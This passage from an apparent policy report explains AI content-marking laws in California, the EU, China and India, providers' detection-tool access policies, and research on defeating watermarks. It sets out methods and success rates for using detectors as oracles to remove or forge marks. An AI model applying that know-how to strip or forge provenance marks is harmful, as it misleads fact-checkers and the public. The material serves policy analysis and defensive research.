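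The Act defines generative AI to include systems that write text, but its marking and detection duties mention only images, video and audio. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's summary, also concludes that AI-generated text falls outside the requirements. California law therefore doesn't help the fact-checker with a memo pasted into an email. If the leak were a photograph of the minister taking an envelope of cash, she could upload it to each covered provider's tool.

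Providers must also embed in the content a hidden record, which the Act calls a latent disclosure, giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The EU's Code requires metadata to record only that content is AI-generated or manipulated, though it encourages signatories to name the company and system. A European outsider can often still learn whose system it was, because a positive result from a provider's own detection tool indicates that the content came from that provider's system.

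The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue under the Act, but private individuals cannot. A provider that went a year without a tool would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day, far below the EU's maximum fine for a large company. The Act's wording leaves open whether a court could count every unmarked image separately, which could make the total much higher.

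### What changed on 30 September

The original rules lasted less than two months. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amending law, SB 1000, on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. The enacted text, available from CalMatters (2026), a news organization that tracks the state's legislation, renames the AI detection tool a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, since the tool looks only for the provider's own record. The tool must still be free to use, accept uploads or links, and have an API.

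SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million users, so a student who puts a small image generator online in California now has the same basic duties as Google. But a provider may send users to somebody else's tool if it meets all the requirements and can read the provider's marks. Small developers that use C2PA could therefore share one checker instead of each building their own. The California law lacks the EU Code's exception that lets small providers charge heavy users.

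Providers also no longer need to mark files with a disclosure after a "minor modification", such as cropping, resizing, changing the color or converting the format. Any required disclosure must now state whether the system created the content or altered it. This could prevent some false accusations, because a photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post from a picture would have a record that the AI had not generated the whole scene.

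The amended Act no longer requires providers to offer users a visible label option. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) quotes Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, as arguing that visible labels encourage people to assume that unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, whether or not either is true. That is a fair point, but hidden records have much the same problem, because people may assume content is authentic when a tool finds no record in it.

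The original law, SB 942, already required disclosures to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards", so Becker overstated the gap in saying that it did not require consistency with widely adopted standards. The new wording is stricter, because disclosures must now comply with or be interoperable with such standards. This should make it easier for other companies' software to read the disclosures.

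Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists, among several smaller changes, a rule about companies that license an AI system and then modify it so that it no longer complies. The provider has no duty to look for violations. If it learns of one, it has 72 hours either to end the customer's right to use the system or to notify the customer, who then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the customer does neither, the provider must report it to the attorney general.

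AI systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities are exempt until 2029, and a provider that falsely describes its system this way faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation. SB 1000 also blocks lawsuits filed before it took effect if the conduct at issue is now legal.

*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (California State Senate, 2026) quotes the chairs of the group that drafted the provider half of the EU's Code, who described the European rules as "aligned" with California's. This is broadly right for images, video and audio, where a provider could satisfy both sets of rules with one free public service. However, a provider could satisfy the Code for some marks by publishing only a specification, while California would still require a usable tool with an API. For text, the two sets of rules are not aligned at all.

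### Platforms start checking in 2027

Under either law, a person who suspects a picture is AI-generated may have to try several providers' tools before one detects anything, and most people will not do that.

From 1 January 2027, California law shifts some of this work to large social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines, which must check content for provenance data (information about its origin and history). A platform counts as large if it had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous year. These platforms must tell users when the data shows that an AI system generated or substantially altered the content, name the system, and let users inspect the details.

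AB 2713, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1000, revised these duties before they took effect. The enacted text (CalMatters, 2026) covers data "associated with" content as well as data inside the file. It also forbids platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from content that people upload, view or download, to the extent technically feasible. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of signed metadata.

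The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes a ban on "the deletion of a digital watermark". This probably refers to AB 2713, but the phrase is easy to misread because the law binds large platforms, not everyone who edits a picture. The law also covers only data that follows or is compatible with a widely adopted standard, so platforms could ignore a watermark that only its provider can read.

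From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required disclosures. From 2028, camera and phone manufacturers must ensure that new devices record by default where a photo or recording came from. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the overall plan as labeling AI content as fake, labeling much of the real content as real, and displaying both kinds of label online.

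### China and India require labels

China's labeling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require providers to add visible or audible labels to many kinds of AI content, including text, and to record the content's origin in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and warn other users if it indicates AI content. If the metadata is missing but the platform finds other signs of AI, the platform must label the content as suspected AI. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

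India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, video or audio must now label the results prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar record with a unique identifier. Large social media companies must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical measures to verify the answers.

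Neither country requires AI providers to give the public a checking tool. In China, anyone can still write software to read the metadata, because a mandatory national standard fixes its format. But an outsider who finds no metadata has no watermark detector from the provider to use instead.

### Who must offer what

| Rule | Who has the duty | What outsiders get | Who can use it | Media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
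| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | Detectable marks; the article names no specific tool | Not specified | Text, images, audio, video |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that signed | A specification, software or online service, normally free | Anyone who may see the content, but providers may limit text watermark detection to experts | Text, images, audio, video |
| California's Act since 30 September 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems publicly accessible in California | A free tool with an API | The public, with reasonable limits to prevent misuse | Images, audio, video |
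| California's platform rules from 1 January 2027 | Platforms with over two million monthly users | Information about origin, shown on the platform | The platform's users | Content with standard provenance data |
| China's labeling measures | Providers and platforms | Labels and metadata, but no checking tool | Anyone who sees the content or reads its metadata | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
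| India's amended rules | Services that create synthetic content, and large social media companies | Labels and metadata, but no checking tool | Anyone who sees the content or reads its metadata | Realistic images, audio, video |

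## How much does a detection tool help people who remove or forge marks?

People who want to defeat marks can also use a public detection tool as a verification oracle. Someone who rewords an AI-written text to remove its watermark normally has to guess whether the rewording was enough. With the tool, they can check, and if the watermark is still there, change a little more and check again.

Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) argue in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* that any tool that gives a yes/no answer can serve as an oracle for an adversary. Hiding the secret key does not prevent this, because the adversary needs only the answer. Some researchers have proposed doing the check with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But the proof still has to reveal whether the detector found the mark.

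The standard reason for keeping text detectors private is the worry that they help people remove or forge marks. Milis and colleagues measured how much an adversary gains from a detector in October 2026, and say nobody had done so before. The gain is whatever the tool lets people do that they couldn't already do. If a single rewrite would have removed the watermark anyway, the tool adds little.

### Why forgery can do more harm than removal

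Removing a mark lets AI content pass unrecognized. A spammer might do this to get past a platform's filter. An outsider who checks the content gets a negative result, which was already weak evidence.

Forgery creates false evidence. Suppose the leaked health ministry memo is genuine, and somebody who wants people to dismiss it circulates a lightly reworded version that carries Claude's watermark. The fact-checker gets a positive result, which is normally strong evidence, and tells her readers that an AI probably wrote the memo. The detector's low false positive rate doesn't protect her, because the rate only measures how often unmarked texts match the pattern by accident.

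Forged marks can also harm the provider. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its image watermark, warns that a forger could use a fake mark to attribute incriminating content to the wrong source. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that a forged mark can discredit an authentic photograph. Genuine marks also lose some of their value once people know that forgery is possible, because someone caught spreading an AI fake can say that an enemy added the mark.

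### Four levels of access

How much an adversary gains depends on what the tool reveals. Milis and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

- no tool
- a yes/no verdict on whether the text carries the mark
- a numerical score for the whole text, such as the probability that unmarked text would match the pattern equally well by chance
- word-by-word scores, which show how much each word contributes to the match

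OpenAI's text detector gives only a yes/no verdict, according to the China Science Daily report *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). Google's published detector can also return "uncertain", which reveals slightly more because an adversary can see when they are close to changing the verdict.

Milis and colleagues explain that an adversary can use a single score for the whole text to estimate word-by-word scores, though this takes at least twice as many queries. They therefore treat the two kinds of score as nearly equivalent, and report no separate success rates for the single score.

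These distinctions matter for marks that depend on a secret key. Signed metadata largely avoids the problem, because checking a signature many times does not help anyone forge one.

### How often removal and forgery succeeded

Milis and colleagues used a collection of open-ended questions and answers from Reddit. To test removal, they had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, write watermarked answers to 1,000 of the questions, averaging 360 tokens. To test forgery, they used 1,000 answers written by people, averaging 220 tokens. They set the detector so that it would wrongly flag one unmarked text in 1,000.

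They then altered each text, either by having another AI model rephrase all of it or by replacing about 10% of its words. Removal succeeded if the detector no longer flagged a watermarked answer, and forgery succeeded if it flagged a human-written one.

The table shows results for two watermarks, each with a single key. One is Gumbel-max, the method in the earlier example about "overcast" and "grey". The other, Maryland, uses the key to select a quarter of the vocabulary at each step and raises the odds of those tokens about sevenfold.

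| Goal and method | Watermark | No tool | Yes/no verdict | Word-by-word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | Gumbel-max | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | Gumbel-max | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Maryland | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
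| Removal by changing 10% of words | Maryland | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Maryland | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | Maryland | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Word-by-word scores make forgery practical. The 56.3% figure is probably more worrying than the 78.6%. It means an adversary could put a Gumbel-max watermark on more than half of the human answers while changing only one word in ten. A forger who wants to discredit a genuine memo needs it to remain recognizable, which it might not be after a complete rephrasing. The 78.6% applies to a watermark that changes the model's word probabilities, whereas the methods that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use leave those probabilities unchanged on average, as Gumbel-max does.

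A yes/no verdict helps much less. It raised the success rate by 11 percentage points when adversaries rephrased text to remove the Gumbel-max watermark. It made almost no difference when they replaced 10% of the words, because a verdict shows when to stop but not which words to change.

### What an adversary can do without a tool

The 70.4% starting point probably understates what people can do without a tool. Milis and colleagues also tested a version of Gumbel-max that picks one of two keys at random for each token. Ordinary rephrasing removed this watermark 82.0% of the time without a tool and 92.9% of the time with a yes/no verdict from one. But rewriting the text more freely without a tool succeeded 93.4% of the time. When two other open models did the rephrasing, removal without a tool succeeded 98.5% and 99.1% of the time, although both models changed the text more.

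An adversary with a yes/no tool can therefore stop sooner and damage the text less. The researchers scored damage by using a language model to compare the meaning of each altered text with that of the original, with 0 meaning no change. Across their four main test watermarks (the two methods, each with one key and with two), rephrasing caused average damage of 0.054 without the tool and 0.046 with it, or about 15% less.

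The saving was larger in a test where the detector checked only one of the two keys and the adversary could replace up to 40% of the words. When the adversary could see the detector's verdict, it removed the mark from 99.1% of texts, with average damage of 0.022. Without the verdict, it replaced the full 40% and succeeded on 91.8%, with average damage of 0.055. This detector was easier to defeat than one that checks both keys, but the result suggests that a verdict can sometimes save an adversary much unnecessary editing.

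The damage score is hard to translate into practical terms. It does not measure whether the facts in a text stayed intact, which matters to a person trying to pass off an AI-written report as their own. A small improvement in the score could still be the difference between a usable report and one that needs correcting by hand.

Removal also seems fairly easy without a tool, judging by OpenAI's own figures. Its detector finds the watermark in 92% of 400-token texts before any changes and in 66% after synonyms replace 10% of the words (樊). The rate falls to 17% once 25% of the words have changed, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The detector has a 1% false positive rate, ten times the rate in the study by Milis and colleagues.

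A detection tool also shows which texts no longer carry the watermark, an advantage the success rates leave out. Someone who rephrases 1,000 Gumbel-max texts without a tool removes the watermark from about 700, but does not know which ones. With a yes/no tool, they remove it from 814, know which ones those are, and can throw the rest away. To a spammer who can produce more text, knowing this may matter more than the extra 11 percentage points. It matters less to a student with one essay, who can rewrite it more heavily.

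### Can a yes/no tool help a forger?

Milis and colleagues conclude that forgery remains a matter of chance when the detector gives only a yes/no verdict. The small increases in the table fit this explanation. If someone submits five versions of a human text to a detector that wrongly flags one text in 1,000, there is about a 0.5% chance that it flags at least one.

The conclusion depends on how many versions people can submit. With no limit, a forger would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get a false positive from this detector, and only about 100 from a detector with a 1% false positive rate. The successful version would test positive for everyone, because the detector computes the same scores each time. A provider that lowers its threshold to catch more watermarked texts also makes this kind of forgery easier, unless it limits queries.

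Some forgeries don't require a detection tool, such as changing a figure in a text that Claude wrote. Somebody could also try to learn a provider's watermark from a large collection of the provider's published outputs. Milis and colleagues found that this let them forge most texts when the watermark used the previous two tokens to compute each score. When it used three, at most 3% of forgeries succeeded.

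Google's published version of SynthID-Text uses four, which should make it harder to learn but also easier to damage by light editing.

### How far these results can be trusted

The comparison doesn't include the watermarks most people will encounter. Milis and colleagues tested SynthID-Text, the method behind the watermarks in Gemini and Claude, only in a modified form in which the provider publishes half of the key. They did not test OpenAI's textGrain, which came out a few days before their paper. They also used only small open-weight models and fairly short texts. Rephrasing without a detection tool removed a two-key Gumbel-max watermark 93.7% and 91.7% of the time on answers from two other open models, so easy removal does not seem to be limited to Qwen.

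Four of the five authors list Meta as an affiliation, and Meta has its own watermark, TextSeal. Meta may have an interest in the paper's argument that providers could make part of their detection public. But the paper's results are also strong evidence against publishing detailed scores, and the researchers say they will release their code, so others should be able to check the results.

They used fairly simple removal methods, and the tool would probably matter less with more sophisticated ones. They cite Diaa and colleagues, who trained models to remove watermarks and evaded every watermark they tested, without querying a detector and with negligible loss of quality. Adversaries with such a model would have little need to query a detector.

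### Images

A yes/no tool seems to matter more for image watermarks. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) tested three watermarking methods on 200 photographs in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* Videoseal and TrustMark use neural networks to add and find the mark, while Broken Arrows, published in 2008, uses a secret key and older signal-processing techniques. The researchers measured how much they had to alter an image before the detector missed the mark.

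When attackers had no detection tool, all three watermarks survived until the alterations were fairly heavy, changing a typical pixel by at least 8 of 255 brightness levels. Videoseal was the most robust, but only slightly more so than Broken Arrows.

By contrast, when the researchers could ask the detector for a yes/no answer up to 2,000 times per image, removing either neural watermark required much less alteration than removing Broken Arrows. The gap was nearly 15 decibels, so the squared error in the pixels was roughly 30 times smaller for the neural watermarks. With full access to the detector, the researchers could remove the neural watermarks by changing a typical pixel by about a quarter of one brightness level, which is too little to see. Broken Arrows still required a change of about 2.5 levels, even when they knew its key.

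Gesny and Giboulot attribute the weakness to blind spots in neural networks, where tiny changes make a detector fail although the picture looks the same. A yes/no tool makes these blind spots easier to find. They tested removal but not forgery, and they left out cropping and rotation, which modern methods usually handle. They also did not test SynthID, the image watermark that both Google and OpenAI use.

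SynthID's image detector is also a neural network, but Google trained it to resist adversaries with limited information and computing power. *SynthID-Image* describes the main goal as ensuring that people who can only query the detector would need too many resources to carry out attacks at scale. This is more modest than stopping a determined adversary who has the detector itself.

Some image marks can be easier to forge than text marks. Wang and colleagues studied two recent watermarking methods that hide the mark in the random noise from which an image generator starts. In a test with SDXL, a widely used open image model, the detectors accepted nearly every forgery. A forger needed only one genuine watermarked image and no detection tool, so keeping the detector private would not have prevented the forgeries.

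Their proposed defense, Tripwire-WM, links the mark to what the image shows. If someone transfers the mark from a picture of a dog to a photograph of a minister, the detector can report the mismatch. In the SDXL test, the detector accepted at most 2.4% of forgeries. However, the defense relies on keeping secret the part of the detector that compares images. When the researchers gave an adversary that part, up to 82.6% of forgeries got through, although an additional check stopped them all. The researchers assumed that forgers could not query the detector, and they say a public version would have to limit queries. The defense could therefore largely prevent forgery by people who have no access to a detection tool, but a provider that adopted it would have more reason to worry about what its public tool reveals.

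### Audio and code

Concern about oracles in audio is much older than generative AI. *Position* (2026), an article about watermarks for 3D scenes, describes the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music industry project on copy protection that gave the public access to a detector imitating one inside a digital music player. Testers had no unmarked originals and no description of the method, but access to the detector was often enough to evade it. The studies that the article cites date from 2001, so they show that the risk is real but not how well today's audio watermarks would resist such attacks.

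A short program has few places for a watermark. Choi and colleagues consider files with 10 to 30 places that could hold one like theirs, such as the style of a variable name or the order of a comparison. They argue that the number of detection queries needed to remove the watermark grows only in proportion to the number of places, so a few dozen might be enough, but they did not test this. When eight variables were renamed without the help of a detection tool, their watermark survived in 97.6% of cases.

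As with text, though, an adversary can remove the watermark without an oracle by having another AI model rewrite the program. Ordinary text watermarks are often too weak to detect in code, so an adversary may not need to remove them.

OpenAI's access rules also differ by medium. Anyone can use its checker for images and audio, which has had an API since 31 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). For text, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says that access starts with researchers. A yes/no verdict seems to help attackers less against text watermarks than against neural image watermarks, so concern about oracles alone would favor more open access for text than for images. But California requires a public tool for images and audio, and text detection is less reliable, which is a separate reason for caution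 about who sees its results.

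## Who should be able to use a detection tool, and what should it reveal?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI let anyone check images and some other files for their marks, but let few outsiders check text. The table shows their policies in late 2026.

| Provider | Files | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anyone can check for signed metadata | Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations, EU civil society groups and some business customers can apply |
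| Google | Anyone can check images, video and audio | No public tool |
| OpenAI | Anyone can check images, audio and PDFs | Research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance or detection can apply |

The fact-checker with the leaked memo can therefore apply to Anthropic, but she has no obvious way to test whether the memo came from ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI describes all other applications for its text detector as "currently outside the program scope". That looks narrower than the Code of Practice permits. Under the Code, which OpenAI signed, providers that restrict access to text detection must admit media, fact-checkers and civil society groups as well as researchers. OpenAI may widen access later, since Rijo reported that it told applicants in October that this was a first phase.

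OpenAI's business customers don't automatically get access to its detector either. A company that turns on watermarking for its own chatbot has to apply separately, and without approval it cannot test whether its texts carry a mark. Anthropic gives some businesses access to its detector for this purpose.

When Google launched its checking portal in 2025, it accepted text, but journalists, media professionals and researchers had to join a waitlist, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. The portal no longer accepts text, but it is now open to everyone and also recognizes files from partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

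A thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, shows the difficulty this causes. The developer of a small European game needed to know whether text from Gemini's API carried a watermark. Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that it didn't, and a later reply corrected this, saying that it did. Nobody else in the thread could test the text to check which answer was right. Google's most recent reply was that a text detection service was in development, with no release date.

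Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, marking content without providing a way to detect the mark does not satisfy the AI Act. Google may give regulators or other experts private access to a text detector, but there is no mention of this in the forum replies.

Meta's and Microsoft's policies are harder to establish, although both companies signed the Code. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that Meta adds both watermarks and C2PA metadata to images, and any C2PA program can read the metadata. Meta has also published code for its text watermark, TextSeal, but the code alone cannot detect a mark made with a secret key. OpenAI says only that marking for its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, varies by model and type of content, and it refers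 customers to Microsoft.

### What the rules let providers restrict

The European Commission's Code lets providers restrict text detectors because such detectors are unreliable, but only until more reliable ones become the state of the art. The Code sets no date or error rate for ending this exception, so providers and regulators could disagree for a long time about whether it has expired.

A separate clause requires signatories to protect access to a detection tool using cybersecurity best practices if uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. The Code also encourages rate limits, which cap the number of checks a user can make in a given period. Neither passage expressly allows a provider to close an image checker to the public, so they probably justify capping queries but not denying the public access.

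Rate limits are hard to reconcile with the Code's promise of free, unlimited checks for newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers. OpenAI lets these groups apply for higher limits on image and audio checks but doesn't guarantee approval, so a newsroom it turned down could reasonably complain.

California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, let a provider place reasonable limits on access to its detection tool to address "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its GenAI system". The word "demonstrable" suggests that the provider needs evidence, so a general worry about verification oracles might not be enough. It is also debatable whether removing the mark from a picture threatens the security of the *system* that made it. The amended Act still allows reasonable limits to prevent misuse. The Act does not require detectors for text.

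### What each safeguard costs honest users

A yes/no verdict helps adversaries much less than a score does, but it also hides information that honest users need. Suppose a detector reports a mark only if unmarked text would match the pattern equally well by chance at most once in 1,000 times. The fact-checker gets the same negative answer whether the figure for her memo is once in 500 or once in two, although she should look for a longer extract to test in the first case and has learned almost nothing in the second.

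Some tools also show where the mark is. Google's Gemini app can report that it found a mark in a video's sound between the 10th and 20th seconds, which would help someone who suspects that a cloned voice was inserted into a real interview. With text, the same detail would show an adversary which sentences to rewrite.

A provider could give the public a verdict and vetted experts the details. The Code encourages such tiers, although its stated aim is to avoid confusing people. Signed metadata doesn't need them. OpenAI's API documentation, *Content provenance*, explains that a check can return the metadata's issuer, the model and the time of generation when available.

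Query limits barely affect occasional users, but they can stop a newsroom from checking 10,000 leaked documents. They also slow down forgers. If a detector wrongly flags one text in 1,000, a forger needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get a false positive, which would take 50 days at 20 checks a day. With 50 accounts it would take one day, so the limit only works if the provider can tell users apart.

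Limits are less effective against removal. Milis and colleagues tested a rephrasing attack in which the adversary submitted increasingly random paraphrases until one passed, and this attack takes only a handful of checks per text. OpenAI's documentation forbids repeated queries to remove or evade a watermark, but an adversary can ignore that rule as long as OpenAI doesn't notice.

Checking users' identities would make limits easier to enforce, but a reporter who logs in and pastes a leaked memo reveals to the provider that her newspaper has it. If the memo came from the provider itself, she might reasonably refuse to use the tool. California's original Act barred providers from collecting personal information from the tool's users, except contact details they volunteered with feedback. That left little room for identity checks on image tools.

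The Code requires providers to delete submitted content immediately after the check. OpenAI says it doesn't store files from its image and audio tools unless the law requires it, and doesn't train models on them. Deletion protects journalists' sources but makes abuse harder to notice. From traffic logs alone, someone testing 200 versions of one essay looks much like someone checking 200 essays. The Code lets providers keep minimal data for a limited time to prevent abuse. That data might include a fingerprint of each text, but a fingerprint could later reveal that someone had submitted a particular leaked document.

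Anthropic's file checker runs on the user's device, so Anthropic never receives a file it would have to delete and has no reason to count queries. A text detector could run locally only if the provider gave users the detection key.

Requiring a minimum text length prevents some misleading negative results. On psychology texts, OpenAI's detector found about 80% of marked passages at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400 tokens, according to Rijo. Refusing anything under 400 tokens would avoid many misses, but it would also exclude most emails, product reviews and social media posts. A minimum length would not make false positives rarer if the provider already adjusts its detection threshold for text length.

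A genuine signed result can still mislead. A writer could rephrase an AI-written article until the detector no longer finds the mark, then show an editor the signed negative result as proof of human authorship. Providers could make this harder by warning in the signed result that a missing mark doesn't show who wrote the text.

### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose a way to open a text detector to everyone while keeping part of it secret. The provider watermarks its text with two keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Researchers suggested publishing part of a watermark key for video as early as 1997. Meta's *TextSeal* already uses two keys, but it does so to make a model's responses more varied.

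For each token, the software picks one of the two keys at random and uses it to choose the token, so about half of the tokens carry the public key's pattern and the rest carry the private key's. If nobody has tampered with the text, its scores under the two keys should be similar. An adversary who uses the public detector can steer only the public score, which makes the two scores diverge.

The provider then runs two tests. The first averages the public and private scores to decide whether the text is marked. The second compares the two scores. If the text counts as marked, a public score far above the private one suggests forgery. If it counts as unmarked, a public score far below the private one suggests removal.

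The following scores are invented examples for 400-token texts, using the Gumbel-max method described earlier. Unmarked text scores about 400 under each key. The provider treats a text as marked if its average score is above 445, and suspects tampering if the gap between its scores is larger than 88. Unmarked text would exceed each threshold by chance about once in 1,000 tests.

| Text | Public score | Private score | Average | Gap | Provider's conclusion |
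|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 406 | 394 | 400 | +12 | No mark |
| AI text | 522 | 518 | 520 | +4 | Genuine mark |
| AI text after an attempt at removal | 350 | 480 | 415 | −130 | Somebody removed the mark |
| Human text after an attempt at forgery | 560 | 400 | 480 | +160 | Somebody forged the mark |

With only the public detector, the fact-checker would find no mark in the third text and a mark in the fourth, and both results would mislead her. She would need the provider to run the private check. A split key therefore lets the public do routine checks but leaves the provider in charge of disputed cases.

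The actual test randomly swaps the public and private scores of individual tokens many times and counts how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one, instead of using a fixed cut-off. If a gap that large almost never appears, somebody has probably tampered with the text.

Splitting the key has drawbacks for honest users. With two tests, about two in 1,000 human-written texts would be wrongly flagged by at least one, up from one in 1,000 with a single test. The public detector is also less sensitive, because it uses only half of the pattern. If the AI text in the table were only 100 tokens long, each score would be about 130. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the cut-off would be about 123 for the average and 134 for the public score alone, so the provider would usually detect the mark and the public would usually miss it.

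### Adversaries who know about the second test

An adversary who knows about the gap test can try to change the text just enough to pass both tests. Milis and colleagues simulated such adversaries, who could see the public score of every token. They kept changing the text somewhat past the point where the public verdict changed, hoping to move the average score without creating a suspicious gap.

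When they forged marks by replacing up to 20% of the words in human texts, as many as 44.7% of the forgeries passed both tests. When they pushed the forgeries further past the public cut-off, more counted as marked, but the gap test caught about two-thirds of those, and only 28.8% passed both tests. Rephrasing the whole text succeeded at most 5.9% of the time.

Adversaries with a detection tool removed the mark by rephrasing up to 98.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for those without one, and damaged the text only slightly more. The gap test caught fewer than 1% of these removals. The split key therefore does little to stop a careful adversary from removing a mark, though removal was already easy without a tool.

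The forgery result is more serious. If nearly half of careful forgeries can pass the provider's private check, a positive result is weak evidence when someone had a strong motive to discredit a genuine document.

However, these figures assume that the provider publishes the key or scores for each token. It could instead keep both keys on its server and let the public query one of them for a yes/no verdict. In the tests on fully public keys, forgery then did no better than chance. Adversaries who edited text past the public cut-off did about as well at evading the provider's full check as adversaries with no tool. The gap test didn't contribute to this result, because edits made without seeing the scores weaken both patterns equally. The protection came from the private half of the mark, which was often still detectable after the public verdict had changed.

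A major advantage of publishing a key rather than hosting a service is that any newsroom or platform could build the detector into its own software and check confidential documents without sending them to the provider. However, the results suggest that publishing the key would also make forgery much easier.

### Why text lacks an equivalent of signed metadata

Anyone can verify a signature in a file's metadata, but only the holder of the private key can create one. In work published in 2025, Fairoze and colleagues tried to give text the same property. In their approach, the provider hides a digital signature in the model's choice of words, and anyone can check it with a public key. Making the detector fully public would then not help anyone create a new signature.

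Milis and colleagues explain why publicly verifiable cryptographic watermarks remain impractical. Some versions work only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives, so light editing can destroy the signature. A digital signature is typically hundreds of bits long and fails if any bit is wrong, whereas an ordinary watermark can lose part of its evidence and still be detectable. Other versions are infeasible to build when the model has little choice of words. No cryptographic method yet combines robustness, speed and public verification.

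An unforgeable signature would not resolve every dispute about the memo, either. Someone could ask Claude to reword a genuine memo, and the reworded version would carry a valid signature.

*Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet* (Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues, 2026) criticizes watermark proposals for not specifying who may check for a mark. The paper proposes interactive watermarks, which work only if the person checking controls part of the prompt. For example, a teacher writes the essay question, and a student may paste it into a chatbot. The fact-checker had no influence over the prompt behind the memo, so this method would not help her.

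### Should providers decide who can check?

The main argument for vetting users is that honest people can do harm by misunderstanding a result. OpenAI said it kept the text detector off the public web because the tool could miss watermarks and produce false positives. Even a correct result can mislead a teacher who takes it as proof of cheating. A provider can teach approved users what a result means and withdraw access from anyone who makes accusations based on one positive result.

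This concern is reasonable, but restricting access to watermark detectors does not stop people from making such accusations. A teacher can already paste an essay into Pangram or ask a chatbot who wrote it. Without a watermark detector, she may not lose much, but she does lose a second kind of evidence that doesn't depend on the student's style and could contradict a mistaken suspicion about whose AI was involved.

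The current arrangements also let a company influence who can investigate its products. The Code lists the groups that qualify for text detection, but leaves each provider to verify who belongs to them. A newspaper examining Claude's role in a disinformation campaign would need Anthropic's approval to use the best tool for detecting Claude's text.

Providers may also have commercial reasons to limit detection. Willison (2024) discusses a *Wall Street Journal* report about watermarking prototypes that OpenAI had built but not released. In an April 2023 OpenAI survey, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, but the company's research also raised concerns about false accusations and losing users. This is a good argument for letting someone other than the provider decide which applicants get access, though it doesn't show that any provider has rejected an applicant for selfish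 reasons.

An independent body, such as a press council, could verify a journalist once on behalf of all providers. The Code already requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, through a common method of access, a public signpost in the content that identifies the right detector, a shared detection service or something equivalent. The fact-checker would then not have to try every provider's detector. But the Code does not require providers to accept each other's vetting, so she might still have to apply to each one.

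Vetting by institution also works poorly for some people. Anthropic accepts applications from educational organizations, so a teacher might get access through her school. OpenAI accepts academic institutions that want to study text detection, a purpose that does not cover checking students' homework.

The Code's list does not include people accused of using AI. Suppose a university disciplines a student because Anthropic's detector found a mark in her essay. A signed result would let her confirm that the university reported it correctly. It would not show how close the score was to the cut-off, and she could not run her older essays through the detector to see whether it wrongly flags them too. To challenge the result properly, she would need the score and a second test by an independent expert.

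Small newsrooms are eligible, but they have fewer people to handle applications. A local reporter may first hear of a text detector on the day a suspicious memo starts to spread, and approval a week later would be too late. Freelancers may also struggle to prove that they belong to "the media".

Image detection tools that anyone can use help people whom a vetting scheme would probably overlook. PetaPixel reports that the winner of a photo competition was disqualified after a SynthID watermark was found in the image. The organizers needed to know whether the image involved AI, though they were not regulators, fact-checkers or researchers.

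Providers could give everyone a yes/no answer for text, with a limit on queries, and reserve scores and unlimited checks for vetted experts. The evidence on removal and forgery gives little reason to oppose this, since a yes/no answer on text helps adversaries only modestly. The risk that people would misinterpret the answers is a stronger objection, but its seriousness is hard to judge while providers publish few error rates for their detectors.

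## How can an AI agent show a website who runs it?

The flight-booking site's operator has to decide what to do about a fast visitor while it is still filling in the form, so a text detector is no use. If the visitor is an honest shopping assistant, its provider may be glad to identify it. Websites have long recognized search engines' crawlers by a name and a list of IP addresses, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the same two methods for many of their bots.

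### Names and addresses

When ChatGPT opens a web page to answer a user's question, the user-agent string in its request contains the name ChatGPT-User. OpenAI uses other names for the crawlers that collect training data, build its search index and check advertisers' pages, so a website can allow one and block another.
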